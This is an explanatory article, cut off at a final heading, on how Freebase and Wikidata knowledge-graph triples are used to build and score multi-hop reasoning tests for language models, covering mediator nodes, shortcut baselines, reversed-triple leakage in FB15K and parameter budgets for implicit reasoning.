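# Freebase-style knowledge-graph triples as a test of multi-hop reasoning in large language models

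## Facts as triples and questions as paths

A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a triple made up of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, as in (Japan, currency used, yen). The entities are the people, places and things that the facts concern. On a diagram, entities are points and relations are labelled arrows between them, so triples that share an entity meet at that point. Google has used such a graph to fill the fact panels in its search results, and researchers use them to write test questions for AI systems.

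Large language models learn many facts while being trained to predict text, and knowledge graphs offer an easy way to test whether they can combine two of those facts. A researcher chains two triples and turns the chain into a question, and the graph supplies the right answer. A correct answer from the model is hard to interpret, however. The model may have combined the two facts, but it may also have recalled the answer directly, guessed well, or followed a loose association between words in the question and words in the answer.

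A graph with three facts is enough to show how this works. It starts from Akira Kurosawa, the film director who made *Seven Samurai*:

- (Akira Kurosawa, nationality, Japan)
- (Japan, currency used, yen)
- Japan has the office of prime minister, which Sanae Takaichi has held since 21 October 2025.

News On Japan's *Takaichi Government Marks One Year With Approval Ratings Above 60%* dates the government's first anniversary to 21 October 2026, so the government began on 21 October 2025. This fact is not yet in the form of a triple.

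A hop is one step along one triple. The question "What is the currency of Akira Kurosawa's home country?" takes two hops, and it never mentions Japan. If e stands for an entity and r for a relation, the steps are:

r1(e1) = e2, or nationality(Akira Kurosawa) = Japan

r2(e2) = e3, or currency used(Japan) = yen

Together, the two hops give r2(r1(e1)) = e3. In this question, Kurosawa is the head entity, Japan is the bridge entity, and the yen is the answer entity. The relation path is "nationality, currency used".

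Writing relations as functions assumes that they are single-valued, meaning that each head entity has exactly one tail entity. Many relations are not. Guu, Miller and Liang (2015), in *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space*, therefore define the answer to a path question as a set. Let G be the graph, s the starting entity, and A(q) the set of answers to a question q. Then:

A(s) = {s}

A(q/r) = {t : (e, r, t) is in G for some e in A(q)}

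Following each new relation r gives the set of all tail entities t that r reaches from any member of the previous set. One of their examples asks where the parents of Tad Lincoln, Abraham Lincoln's son, lived. The hop along "parents" can produce two people, and the hop along "location" then collects the places linked to either of them. In the Kurosawa question, every set has one member, so the hops reduce to the functions above. A path can also follow a relation backwards, and going out and back along the same relation can reach entities other than the starting point. For example, following "nationality" from Kurosawa to Japan and then backwards reaches every Japanese person in the graph.

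### Freebase and its frozen copy

Much of this research uses Freebase, a public knowledge graph that Metaweb launched in 2007 and that volunteers could edit. Google bought Metaweb in 2010. Douglas (2014) wrote in *Announcement*, on behalf of Google's Knowledge Graph team, that Google had thought of Freebase as a "Wikipedia for structured data" and now preferred to support Wikidata, a younger, fast-growing Wikimedia project. Freebase stopped accepting edits on 31 March 2015 and went offline on 2 May 2016.

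Only a small part of Freebase moved to Wikidata. *From Freebase to Wikidata* (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2016) reports that the last version of Freebase held about 3 billion triples on 48 million topics. Setting aside labels, identifiers, descriptions and material with licensing problems left about 442 million useful facts. The team could match only 9.5% of the topics to Wikidata entries, partly because Freebase held millions of musical recordings and book numbers that Wikidata did not list. Wikidata's editors also distrusted the quality of the data (Freebase classed the city of Boston as a person, for example) and wanted a source for each fact. The team produced 14 million new statements and put them into a tool where volunteers could approve or reject each one.

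Google left the final data dump online, and researchers have used it ever since. Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Freebase and Dataset Creation for Robust Evaluation*, reviewed the 2022 papers of 12 leading conferences and found 53 that used the standard data for predicting missing triples. Of these, 48 used data from Freebase and 8 from Wikidata. More recently, *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists four Freebase question sets among its tests, and *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) describes two of them, WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions, as the dominant benchmarks in the field.

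Researchers still use Freebase for practical reasons. The makers of these question sets wrote their reference queries with Freebase's identifiers, so the queries run only on Freebase. Because the graph never changes, every research group also has the same correct answers, which keeps old and new scores comparable. But the graph contains nothing after 2015. Its most recent prime minister of Japan can only be Shinzo Abe, so a test that relied on it would mark a model wrong for naming Takaichi. Questions about the present need a source that is still updated, such as Wikidata.

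### Relation names and mediator nodes

A relation name in Freebase reads like a file path. In `/people/person/nationality`, "people" is the subject area, "person" is the type of entity to which the relation applies, and "nationality" is the relation proper. The data dump uses full stops in place of the later slashes, as Chah (2017), in *freebase-triples*, explains, so the same relation also appears in papers as `people.person.nationality`. Entities have codes instead of names. Barack Obama is `/m/02mjmr`. A fact about someone's nationality in *FB15k 237*, a small extract of Freebase that researchers use for predicting missing triples, looks like this:

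`/m/05bp8g /people/person/nationality /m/03_3d`

A nationality fits easily into a triple, which links two entities. Takaichi's term as prime minister does not, because it involves a country, an office, a person and a date. Splitting such a fact into separate triples fails when someone holds an office twice. Abe was prime minister from September 2006 to September 2007 and again from December 2012 to September 2020. Four triples linking those dates directly to Abe would not show which start date goes with which end date.

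Freebase gets round this with a mediator node, a nameless entry that stands for one term of office and ties its parts together. (Freebase's own term is Compound Value Type, or CVT.) In Freebase's style, Takaichi's term would take four triples:

| Head entity | Relation | Tail entity |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | `government.governmental_jurisdiction.governing_officials` | nameless node |
| nameless node | `government.government_position_held.office_position_or_title` | Prime Minister of Japan |
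| nameless node | `government.government_position_held.office_holder` | Sanae Takaichi |
| nameless node | `government.government_position_held.from` | 21 October 2025 |

These are real Freebase relations. *UnifiedSKG* (2022), a collection of language tasks on structured data, shows the relation names for officials, office and holder in a question about the king of Spain, and Pellissier Tanon and colleagues give the name for the start date. Wikidata attaches the dates to the main fact as qualifiers, so Obama's presidency takes one statement there and more than six facts in Freebase. Wikidata also labels its relations differently. *A Dataset for Hyper-Relational Extraction and a Cube-Filling Approach* (2022) lists "country of citizenship" (P27), where Freebase has nationality, and "head of government" (P6) and "position held" (P39) for offices.

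Because of mediator nodes, the number of hops in a published test depends partly on how its makers stored the facts. Answering "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" requires one fact, but in Freebase the path from Japan to Takaichi takes two hops, plus a check on the office and the date. Some datasets remove the mediator node and join the relations on either side of it. Iferroudjene, Charpenay and Zimmermann found in *FB15k-CVT* that 144 of the 237 relations in the extract above are joined pairs. One of them is `/government/government_office_category/officeholders./government/government_position_held/jurisdiction_of_office`, where the full stop marks the missing node. It links an office to a country in one hop but loses the holder and the dates. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues point out that nobody can reverse the joining, since the information is gone.

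One question in ComplexWebQuestions asks for the currency of the country where the politician Atef Sedki held office. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2025) lists the paths its system retrieved for this question. One runs from Sedki along `government.politician.government_positions_held` to a mediator node, `m.0g9442f`, and then along the office's jurisdiction to Egypt. Another runs from Sedki along `people.person.nationality` directly to Egypt. A system that ignored the office and used only nationality would still find the right country and currency, so a correct answer doesn't show that the system followed the path through the office.

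### From triple to text

A triple has to be turned into text before it can be used to test a language model. The most common method is a template, a fixed sentence for each relation with a gap for the entity. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) turns (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono) into "The spouse of John Lennon is" and lets the model continue. Templates can also be nested, as in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which takes one hop from the song to Lennon and another from Lennon to Ono. Biran and colleagues wrote a template by hand for each relation and produced 82,020 such two-hop prompts from Wikidata. The Kurosawa chain would become "The currency of the country of citizenship of Akira Kurosawa is".

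Templates are easy to mass-produce, but short ones leave out the dates that a mediator node holds. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) pairs "The name of the head of government of France is" with Élisabeth Borne, who left that office in January 2024. The correct answer depends on the date, which the sentence doesn't give. Currency sentences from the same list, such as the one pairing Poland with the złoty, go out of date far more slowly.

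Questions in ordinary English read more naturally but take more work to write. *SynthWorlds* (2025) does part of that work with a language model, which is given a chain of simple questions with their answers and asked for a single question that hides the bridge entities. In one example, the chain runs from the place where Billy Giles died (Belfast) to the part of the United Kingdom where Belfast lies (Northern Ireland) to the currency there (the pound sterling). The combined question is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" It sounds like a two-hop question, though it is built from three facts. Many people could answer it without the middle fact because they already know that Belfast uses the pound.

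The remaining option is to remove the familiar names. A model given `/m/05bp8g` in place of a person's name is unlikely to recall anything about that person. *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025) uses a milder version, writing a graph out as text and replacing the real entities with invented names so that the model has to rely on the graph in front of it. Both versions usually leave the relations readable, so a model can still infer from "nationality" that the missing entity is a country, which narrows the possible answers considerably.

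### Three tasks from the same triples

The triples about Kurosawa and Japan can serve in three quite different tests.

In link prediction, researchers remove a triple from the graph and ask a system to fill in the missing entity using the other triples. For instance, the system might be given (Akira Kurosawa, nationality, ?). This works only if patterns in the remaining triples are strong enough to single out the missing entity. Kurosawa's birthplace, Tokyo, would be a good clue. Guu and colleagues give the real example of Tad Lincoln, who had an entry in Freebase in May 2015 but no ethnicity listed. A system might infer it from his parents. In their notation, filling in a missing triple is a path question with a single relation.

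When the graph is supplied, the system receives the question together with the whole graph or the part of it around the head entity. The system must pick out the relevant links and follow them in the right order. For the question about the king of Spain, the input in *UnifiedSKG* is a long string of triples about Spain, most of them irrelevant, and the model has to write a formal query that selects the right office and the right year.

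In closed-book answering, the model gets only the question. To succeed, it must have learned both facts in training and use the answer to one as the starting point for the other. A wrong answer is harder to interpret here, since the model may lack one of the facts. Biran and colleagues therefore also ask about each hop separately. They count an error as a failure to combine the facts only if the model can name the performer of *Imagine* and the spouse of John Lennon but still gets the two-hop prompt wrong.

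Even in the simpler systems that came before today's language models, learning individual facts did not guarantee the ability to chain them. Guu and colleagues trained several models that represent entities as lists of numbers on single Freebase triples, then tested them on path questions whose every triple had been in the training data. One model ranked the correct answer above only 49.3% of the wrong candidates on average, about what a random ordering would achieve. Training it on whole paths raised this to 82.1%. The difficulty depended on the model's design, since another model, TransE, reached 85.3% without any training on paths.

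Anyone testing a language model must also decide whether it may write anything before its answer. If it may, it can produce a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) gives a typical example. A model receives the invented fact that Grace Chihana heads the government of Malawi, and is then asked who leads the home country of the poet Jack Mapanje. The model writes that Mapanje comes from Malawi, which it had to remember, and then applies the fact from the prompt. After it has written "Malawi", only a one-hop question remains.

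A model that has to answer at once can't write out intermediate steps. If it completes the Kurosawa sentence with "yen" by way of Japan, that step happens inside its own computation, and researchers call this latent reasoning. With written steps, a reader can at least check whether the model named the right bridge entity. Without them, the only visible evidence is the word "yen", which a model could also produce because Kurosawa, Japan and the yen so often appear in the same texts.

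## Why countries, currencies and offices make convenient test material

Many tests include questions like the one about Kurosawa's currency. *Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026) extends the 82,020 two-hop questions of Biran and colleagues to five languages. The bridge entity is a country in 18,893 of those 82,020 questions (23%), and only people are more common, with 23,804. Countries, currencies and offices suit test makers because the questions are easy to write and a program can mark the answers. But some of the same properties let a model score well without combining any facts.

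### One stored answer

A country normally has one currency, one capital and one head of government at a time, and most people have one nationality, so a program can mark an answer by comparing it with one stored name. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) mark answers this way in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, where some tasks ask the model to name the capital of the country containing each of 1,385 landmarks and 743 parks. Kim and colleagues rely on the same property across languages. They write each question in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and keep it only if the answer is the same Wikidata entity in all five.

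Some questions have more than one correct answer, which complicates marking. Panama uses both the balboa and the US dollar, South Africa has three capitals, and a dual citizen leads to two countries on the first hop. The marking program also needs a list of acceptable names, since "sterling", "British pound" and "pound sterling" are all correct. Border changes can also make an answer ambiguous. Franz Kafka was born in 1883 in Prague, which was then in Austria-Hungary and is now in the Czech Republic, so the currency of his country of birth is either the gulden or the koruna, depending on which country the graph's editors entered. Testers can drop such cases, but the test will then over-represent people from countries with settled borders.

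### Facts that most models know

Nearly every language model can name the currency of Japan, so a wrong answer to the Kurosawa question is unlikely to come from not knowing the facts. With more obscure facts, wrong answers are harder to interpret. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks gives a person and asks who founded the university that person attended. A small model (Meta's Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters) got both single facts and the combination right on fewer than ten of 4,996 such questions. It may have been unable to combine the facts, or it may never have learned some of them, such as who founded Bowdoin College. The two tasks that go from a place to its country to a capital gave enough correct cases for analysis.

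A tester has to ask about each hop separately, as Biran and colleagues do. Kim and colleagues do this too, and they also drop any question that the model gets right from either of two control prompts designed to catch shortcuts. For Llama 3.1 70B in English, 10,059 of the 82,020 questions remained, and the model got 6,521 of those wrong.

Some of these errors may still come from unreliable recall. *Composition Collapse* (2026) separately checks whether the model answers each sub-question correctly, which is the usual test, and whether it knows each underlying fact stably. The second check removed between 14% and 48% of the cases that had passed the first. With only the first check, a researcher would have counted all of those cases as failures to combine facts. This problem probably affects currencies and capitals less than the questions about order in time that *Composition Collapse* uses,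 but that may not hold for minor countries or small models.

### The country as a hub

Many relations lead to a country, and many lead from one. People have nationalities, and films, songs and video games have countries of origin. A country, in turn, has a currency, a capital, an anthem, a head of state and a central bank. In the data of Kim and colleagues, "country of citizenship" is the first hop of 10,468 questions and "country of origin" of 8,272. The most common second hops from a country are "head of state" (7,862 questions), "capital" (4,635), "currency" (4,141) and "anthem" (2,161). Only 313 questions start with a country as the head entity.

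Suppose a tester has the nationalities of 1,000 people from 100 countries, and five facts about each country. These 1,500 triples are enough to produce 5,000 questions, five for each person. For Kurosawa, the questions are about the yen, Tokyo, the Japanese anthem, the emperor and the Bank of Japan. The tester needs only six templates, one for nationality and five for the second hop.

But those 5,000 questions test only 500 different second hops. A model that wrongly takes Sydney for the capital of Australia will fail the capital question for every Australian in the set, and the tester may read ten repetitions of one mistake as ten failures to combine facts. Questions about large countries also outnumber those about small ones if the tester doesn't control the mix. Biran and colleagues started with the bridge entities that have the most statements in Wikidata, which favours well-known entities,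 and then looked for facts on either side. To keep a few types from dominating the analysis, they then drew at most 100 correctly answered questions for each type of bridge entity.

Another drawback of the hub is that someone's birthplace, nationality and workplace usually correspond to the same country, so a model can confuse these relations and still give the right currency, as in the earlier question about Atef Sedki.

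### What always answering "euro" would score

Many countries share a currency, so a tester should find out how well a model could score by always giving the same answer. The European Central Bank's guide *Our money* lists 21 of the 27 European Union states as euro countries. Andorra, Monaco, San Marino and Vatican City use the euro by formal arrangement, and Montenegro and Kosovo use it without one. That makes 27 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so always answering "euro" would score about 14% on a test with one person from each country.

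Real tests don't look like that, because the famous people in a knowledge graph don't come evenly from all countries. The table uses invented numbers for a test that asks "What is the currency of the birth country of X?" about 1,000 people. It compares two ways of guessing. The first always answers "euro". The second goes by how the name sounds, answering "US dollar" for English-sounding names, "yen" for Japanese ones, "Indian rupee" for Indian ones and "euro" for names that sound mainland European.

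| Country of birth | People in the test | Right by always answering "euro" | Right by the sound of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro countries | 400 | 400 | 360 |
| United States | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| India | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Elsewhere | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **400** | **660** |

(The 40 euro cases that the second method misses are Irish people with English-sounding names.)

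Now suppose a model scores 70%. Call this score s, the score from guessing b, and the share of questions for which the model really used the facts k. If the model guesses whenever it can't use the facts, then s = k + (1 − k)b, which gives

k = (s − b) / (1 − b)

A score of 70% means k = 50% against the "euro" baseline of 40%, but only about 12% against the 66% baseline from names. The formula assumes that guessing works as well on the questions the model can't answer properly as on the others, which is rarely quite true, but the comparison still shows how much the meaning of a score depends on the baseline.

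Choosing equal numbers of people for each currency keeps a model from scoring well by always guessing the most common one. With ten currencies and 100 people for each, always answering "euro" scores 10%. Balancing does little to stop a model from guessing the country from a person's name, since "Akira Kurosawa" still suggests Japan. A model that guesses Japan from the name and then recalls the yen has used one known fact and one guess, so it neither combined two known facts nor simply got lucky.

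A currency question also specifies the type of answer, and fewer than two hundred currencies are in circulation. The prompt can narrow the possible answers further. Khandelwal and Pavlick put ten solved examples of the same task before each question, so in the landmark task a model has read the names of ten capital cities before it has to name one.

### Answers hidden in names

Sometimes the question contains all or most of the answer. The answer to "What is the capital of the country where the University of Washington is located?" is Washington, D.C., so a model that merely repeats "Washington" from the question will be right, or close enough for a lenient grader, without using the United States as a bridge. Khandelwal and Pavlick's data has a clearer case. The head entity is a car, the Toyota Alphard, its maker is Toyota, and the company's headquarters are in the city of Toyota. In their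 example for university founders, which runs from the scholar Ezra Abbot to Bowdoin College to James Bowdoin, the bridge supplies the founder's surname.

Biran and colleagues use two shortened prompts to find questions that a model can answer without multi-hop reasoning. One leaves out the head entity ("The spouse of the performer is"), and if the model still answers correctly, it is probably naming a popular entity. The other leaves out the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"), which catches answers that come from a direct link between the head entity and the answer. They discard any question that the model answers correctly from either prompt, which removed between 10% and 14% of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model. Kim and colleagues use the same idea. If a model answers "Ottawa" to "What is the capital of Stephen Harper?", they drop the question about the capital of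 Harper's country.

This second control probably removes some good questions. A model that reads the odd sentence about Harper, a former prime minister of Canada, might fill in the missing relation and go from Harper to Canada to Ottawa, which is the combination of facts the test is meant to find. This problem particularly affects country questions, because a person's name usually suggests only one country.

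### Office-holders and dates

"Head of government" is a less convenient relation than "currency" because its answer depends on a date that short templates leave out, as in the earlier sentence about Élisabeth Borne.

Morocco is a recent example. The National's *Morocco government sworn in under first female Prime Minister Fatima El Mansouri* (2026) reports the change in mid-October 2026. A model trained on text from 2025 will name Aziz Akhannouch, who had been prime minister since 2021. If asked who heads the government of the runner Hicham El Guerrouj's country, this model could correctly connect El Guerrouj to Morocco, follow the second hop to Akhannouch, and still give the wrong answer. With an outdated answer key, the answer would count as correct. Questions about Morocco's currency or capital don't have this problem. Neither does a question about its head of state, King Mohammed VI,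 so it matters whether the template says "head of government" or "head of state".

A tester can't assume that an election changes the answer either. Cole (2026) reports in *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power* that Sweden voted in September 2026 and that its parliament confirmed Ulf Kristersson for a second term as prime minister on 30 November. The government is new, but the triple is the same except for its start date. Pedro Sánchez had just lost a snap election in Spain at that point and was still in office as acting prime minister.

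One way to handle facts that change is to store their dates. *PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) contains 6,172 questions about the present, such as which team a footballer plays for now or played for before the current one. The questions are built from Wikidata facts that each include a head entity, a relation, a tail entity, a start time and an end time. Each question comes with a database query that can be rerun to update the answer. The published answers cover December 2021 and December 2023, so a tester can check one model against both dates.

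In their opening example, they asked several models which team Cristiano Ronaldo currently played for and who coached that team. GPT-3.5 answered Manchester United and Ole Gunnar Solskjær. Ronaldo had by then left for Al-Nassr in Saudi Arabia, but Solskjær did coach Manchester United during part of Ronaldo's time there. Mistral-7B answered Real Madrid and José Mourinho, who also coached Ronaldo at that club. Falcon-7B answered Manchester United and Zlatan Ibrahimović, who was a player. Scoring by text comparison gives all three models zero, though GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B may well have combined facts that were merely out of date.

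*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether models that can search the web avoid this problem. It covered eight models released between February and May 2026. The test cases were 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, taken from Wikidata, along with 2,078 deaths. Each case had a direct question and a request that depends on the change without mentioning it. For example, Anne Hidalgo stopped being mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026. The direct question is whether she is currently the mayor. The indirect request is for leaders of major European capitals who could sign a pledge about the "15-minute city" on behalf of their cities. To answer the request well, a model has to connect the idea to Paris, which is closely associated with it, and then identify the current mayor.

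The team kept an indirect request only if the model had recommended the former office-holder in all three attempts without its search tool. With search on, they counted an answer as correct if it no longer recommended that person.

The models nearly always found the change when asked directly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using Google's search tool and low reasoning effort, was right on 99.5% of direct questions about offices but only 60% of indirect ones. With the companies' own search tools, the median drop across models from direct to indirect questions was 18.7 points at low effort and 15 points at high effort, though OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost only 5 points at high effort. The median drops were larger for deaths, at 40.5 points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to check whether someone still holds an office than whether someone is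 still alive, because offices change hands routinely.

To find out why, the researchers used a second set-up in which all the models had the same search tool and every query could be read. In the median case, half of the failures on offices came from runs where the model never directly checked whether the person still held the post. Raising the effort setting helped mainly because the models then searched for this more often. The scoring may overstate the models' performance, since an answer passes if it drops the old name, even if the new name is also wrong. The test also differs from closed-book questions, because the model could have looked up the missing fact but often didn't realise that its answer depended on it.

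### Harder relations

Birth years, parents and founders avoid several of these problems and bring others:

| Relation | Answers per head | Heads per answer | How easily guessed | Does the fact change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | Usually one | 27 countries for the euro, one for many others | Easily | Rarely (Bulgaria adopted the euro in 2026) |
| Nationality of a person | Usually one | Up to about 1.4 billion | Often, from the name | Rarely |
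| Head of government of a country | One at a time | Usually one | Sometimes, for famous leaders | Every few years, at irregular times |
| Birth year of a person | One | Millions | The decade often, the exact year seldom | Never |
| Parent of a person | Two | A few | The surname often, the full name seldom | Never |
| Founder of an organisation | Often several | Usually few | Seldom, unless the organisation has the founder's name | Never |

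Wikidata has plenty of these harder facts. "Founded by" is the second hop in 7,958 of the questions in Kim and colleagues, more than "currency" and "anthem" together, and "father" is the second hop in 2,592. The difficulty is in deciding which answers to accept when, for example, a company has four founders, and in finding people and organisations that the model knows.

Numbers avoid both difficulties if the people are famous enough, and they make good bridges because they can't be guessed from a name. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts mention Tesla and radon together, so association helps little. Models from 2024 combined facts through a year far less often than through a country, but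 the newer models in the post do better with numbers. Without writing out any steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%.

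## Predicting missing triples

Freebase always had gaps. More than 93% of the people in it have no recorded place of birth (Liu, Cuenca Grau et al., 2023, *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion*). Researchers developed link prediction to fill such gaps. They train a system on most of a graph's triples and test it on the rest.

The system usually scores every entity in the graph and ranks them. Researchers then report how often the right entity came first, or the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages one divided by the right entity's position. First place counts as 1, second as 0.5 and tenth as 0.1. Other correct answers don't count against the system. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hidden triple that links Tim Burton to *Edward Scissorhands*. A system that ranks *Alice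 in Wonderland* higher isn't penalized, because Burton made that film too.

### A rule with two hops

Suppose that a researcher hides the triple (Portugal, located in, Europe) and leaves these two in the graph:

- (Portugal, neighbour of, Spain)
- (Spain, located in, Europe)

A system can still find the answer if it has learned the following rule:

neighbour of(x, y) and located in(y, z) ⇒ located in(x, z)

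The hidden triple, which places Portugal in Europe, can be inferred because Portugal is a neighbour of Spain and Spain is located in Europe. This takes two hops with Spain as the bridge entity, much like the question about Kurosawa's currency. Unlike the currency question, which mentions both relations, this one mentions only "located in", so the system has to learn from other countries in the graph that following "neighbour of" and then "located in" tends to lead to the same place as "located in" alone. Link prediction can therefore require a system both to learn a rule from examples and to apply it to a new case.

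Rules like this are rarely perfect. Spain also borders Morocco, so the same rule would put Spain in Africa. Guu and colleagues measure how reliable a rule is by its precision. If P is the set of entity pairs that the path connects and R is the set that the relation connects, then:

precision = |P ∩ R| / |P|

If the path "neighbour of, located in" connects 50 pairs of entities and "located in" directly connects 45 of them, the rule's precision is 0.9. The rule that people were born where their parents lived is a sensible guess but often wrong.

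Older systems can learn rules like these when the graph is small and tidy. The Countries dataset, which Peng and Zhang (2020) use in *LineaRE*, has only 244 countries, 23 subregions, 5 regions and the two relations above. Its hardest task takes three hops, from a country to its neighbour, to the neighbour's subregion, then to the region. TransE scores 0.96 out of 1 on this task.

TransE is simple enough to show how a system can follow a path without looking anything up. It represents each entity as a point x and each relation as a shift w, so following a relation means adding its shift. The score of a candidate answer t for a path of k relations starting from s is:

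score = −‖x_s + w_1 + … + w_k − x_t‖²

The candidate closest to where the shifts end gets the highest score. Each shift lands slightly off target, and Guu and colleagues found that these errors build up along the path. Training on whole paths, the remedy described earlier, also helped with paths that had a link missing. On such paths, one of their models ranked the right answer above 49.4% of the wrong candidates before this training and 70.6% after. For single missing triples, it put the right answer in its top ten 76.4% of the time, up from 70.2%. TransE, which was already better at this, did not improve on single Freebase triples, but it gained more than the other models on single triples from WordNet, a database of English words.

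### Reversed copies in FB15K

In 2013, Bordes and colleagues, who created TransE, released FB15K, an extract of Freebase that became the standard test for predicting missing triples. They kept entities and relations that appeared at least 100 times, which gave 14,951 entities, 1,345 relations and 592,213 triples, and split the triples at random into training, validation and test sets.

The random split caused a problem because Freebase stored many facts twice, once in each direction. Akrami and colleagues give the film *A Room with a View* as an example:

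- in one direction: (James Ivory, film, A Room with a View)
- in the other: (A Room with a View, directed by, James Ivory)

If the first triple lands in the training set and the second in the test set, the question is (A Room with a View, directed by, ?). A program can answer it without any background knowledge of films. It compares the entity pairs under "film" with those under "directed by" and finds that most are the same pairs reversed. It then does one lookup to find the training triple in which *A Room with a View* is the tail of "film", and returns the head, James Ivory.

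Akrami and colleagues found that 41,529 of the 59,071 test triples, about 70%, had their reverse in the training set. They wrote a program that treated two relations as reverses of each other if more than 80% of their pairs matched. The program ranked the right answer first 71.6% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the best trained system. They also point out that such predictions are unnecessary in practice, because Freebase added both directions of a fact together.

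Toutanova and Chen had noticed the problem earlier. In *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (2015), they found that 80.9% of test triples joined two entities that already had a direct link in the training set, through any relation and in either direction. To build a harder test, they took the 401 most frequent relations and kept only one of any two that shared at least 97% of their entity pairs, in the same or reversed order. This left 237 relations, hence the name FB15K-237. They also dropped every validation and test triple whose two entities had a direct link in training.

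After this clean-up, no test question has a one-hop route from the given entity to the answer. Scores fell sharply. The best system that Akrami and colleagues tested on FB15K-237 had an MRR of 0.355, compared with 0.79 on FB15K. But removing one-hop routes doesn't guarantee that a two-hop route exists or that following one would give the right answer.

### Language models trained only on triples

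Most of this work used systems built for graphs. Wang, Tan and colleagues (ICML 2026), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, instead trained language models on FB15K-237 to find out how large a model must be to reason implicitly. They define implicit reasoning as latent reasoning that draws new conclusions from learned facts.

Wang and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so the triples were its only source of knowledge. The models follow the design of Meta's Llama and range from 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The paper reports that the graph has 14,505 entities, 237 relations and 310,116 triples. The triple count combines the standard training, validation and test sets, so the models must have trained on fewer. Toutanova and Chen count 14,541 entities. *Random Entity Quantization for Parameter-Efficient Compositional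 Knowledge Graph Representation* (2023) also gives 14,505, and leaves out test triples with entities that never occur in training.

Wang and colleagues wrote the triples in three ways. In the first, GPT-4 turned each triple into a sentence. In the second, fixed templates produced sentences such as "American History X is featured under the drama film genre on Netflix." In the third, random numbers replaced the entities and relations, so the same fact became "1254 22 765". This removed any clues in the names, such as the hint of Japan in "Akira Kurosawa".

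The test had 1,000 questions about triples that the model had not seen. Each question gave a head entity, a relation and ten possible tails, made up of the right one and nine others drawn at random. The model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability. Wang and colleagues also calculated the test loss, the average of −log P(right tail | head, relation), which is lower when the model gives the right tail a higher probability.

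Larger models always fitted the training triples better. On unseen triples, the test loss was U-shaped, falling and then rising as models grew, most clearly after long training. The very large models had overfitted, learning the training triples so closely that they did worse on new ones. This happened with all three versions of the data, but only the random numbers gave a clean pattern that was stable from run to run.

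A large model can do as well as a smaller one if its training stops early enough, so Wang and colleagues don't claim that the U-shaped curve shows large models reason worse. They instead compare models by the lowest test loss each reaches during training. They define the optimal model size as the smallest size whose lowest loss is within a small margin of the best loss at any size. They prove that this size settles on a fixed value as training gets longer, provided that all smaller models stay clearly worse.

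### Graph search entropy

To find out what determines the optimal size, Wang and colleagues built synthetic graphs with known rules. A program first generates rules of two to four hops, like the one about neighbours. It then adds entities one at a time, tending to link each to entities that already have many links, as happens in real graphs. It periodically searches for chains that match a rule and adds the triple that the rule implies.

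They then varied one property at a time. More triples or more relations increased the optimal size and improved the models' answers. Raising the share of deducible triples in the training data did the same at first, but the effect levelled off. Changing the number of rules between 5 and 50 hardly affected the optimal size.

They sum up a graph's complexity in one number, the graph search entropy. It measures how unpredictable a random walk through the graph is. Let A be the table of which entities link to which, λ its largest eigenvalue (roughly, the number of ways to continue at each step), and ψ the matching eigenvector. The least predictable walk moves from entity i to entity j with probability

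S_ij = (A_ij / λ)(ψ_j / ψ_i)

and spends a share ρ_i = ψ_i² / ‖ψ‖² of its time at entity i. Adding up the probabilities of all links from i that have relation r gives S^r_ir, the chance that the walk follows r next. The uncertainty about the relation is then

H^r(G) = −Σ_i ρ_i Σ_r S^r_ir log S^r_ir

and for a graph with N_e entities the graph search entropy is

H(G) = N_e (log λ + H^r(G)).

For example, a graph might have 10,000 entities, each linked to eight others, two through each of four relations. At each step, the walk has eight equally likely next entities, which is log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty, and four equally likely relations, which is 2 bits. The graph search entropy is therefore 10,000 × (3 + 2) = 50,000 bits.

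In the synthetic experiments, the optimal model size rose roughly linearly with graph search entropy (R² = 0.85), by about 124 parameters per bit. At that rate, the 50,000 bits in the example would require about 6.2 million parameters. The inverse, about 0.008 bits per parameter, is the paper's main figure. Wang and colleagues then calculated the graph search entropy of FB15K-237, and the fitted line predicted an optimal size very close to the one they had observed.

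Allen-Zhu and Li found earlier that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, 250 times the figure Wang and colleagues found for reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because reasoning is harder than memorising and because the two studies measure different quantities. Their study measures uncertainty in a random walk, while Allen-Zhu and Li measure stored facts, so the ratio of 250 does not show how much harder reasoning is. Wang and colleagues also caution that their results do not apply directly to models trained on ordinary text.

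### Choosing between ten options

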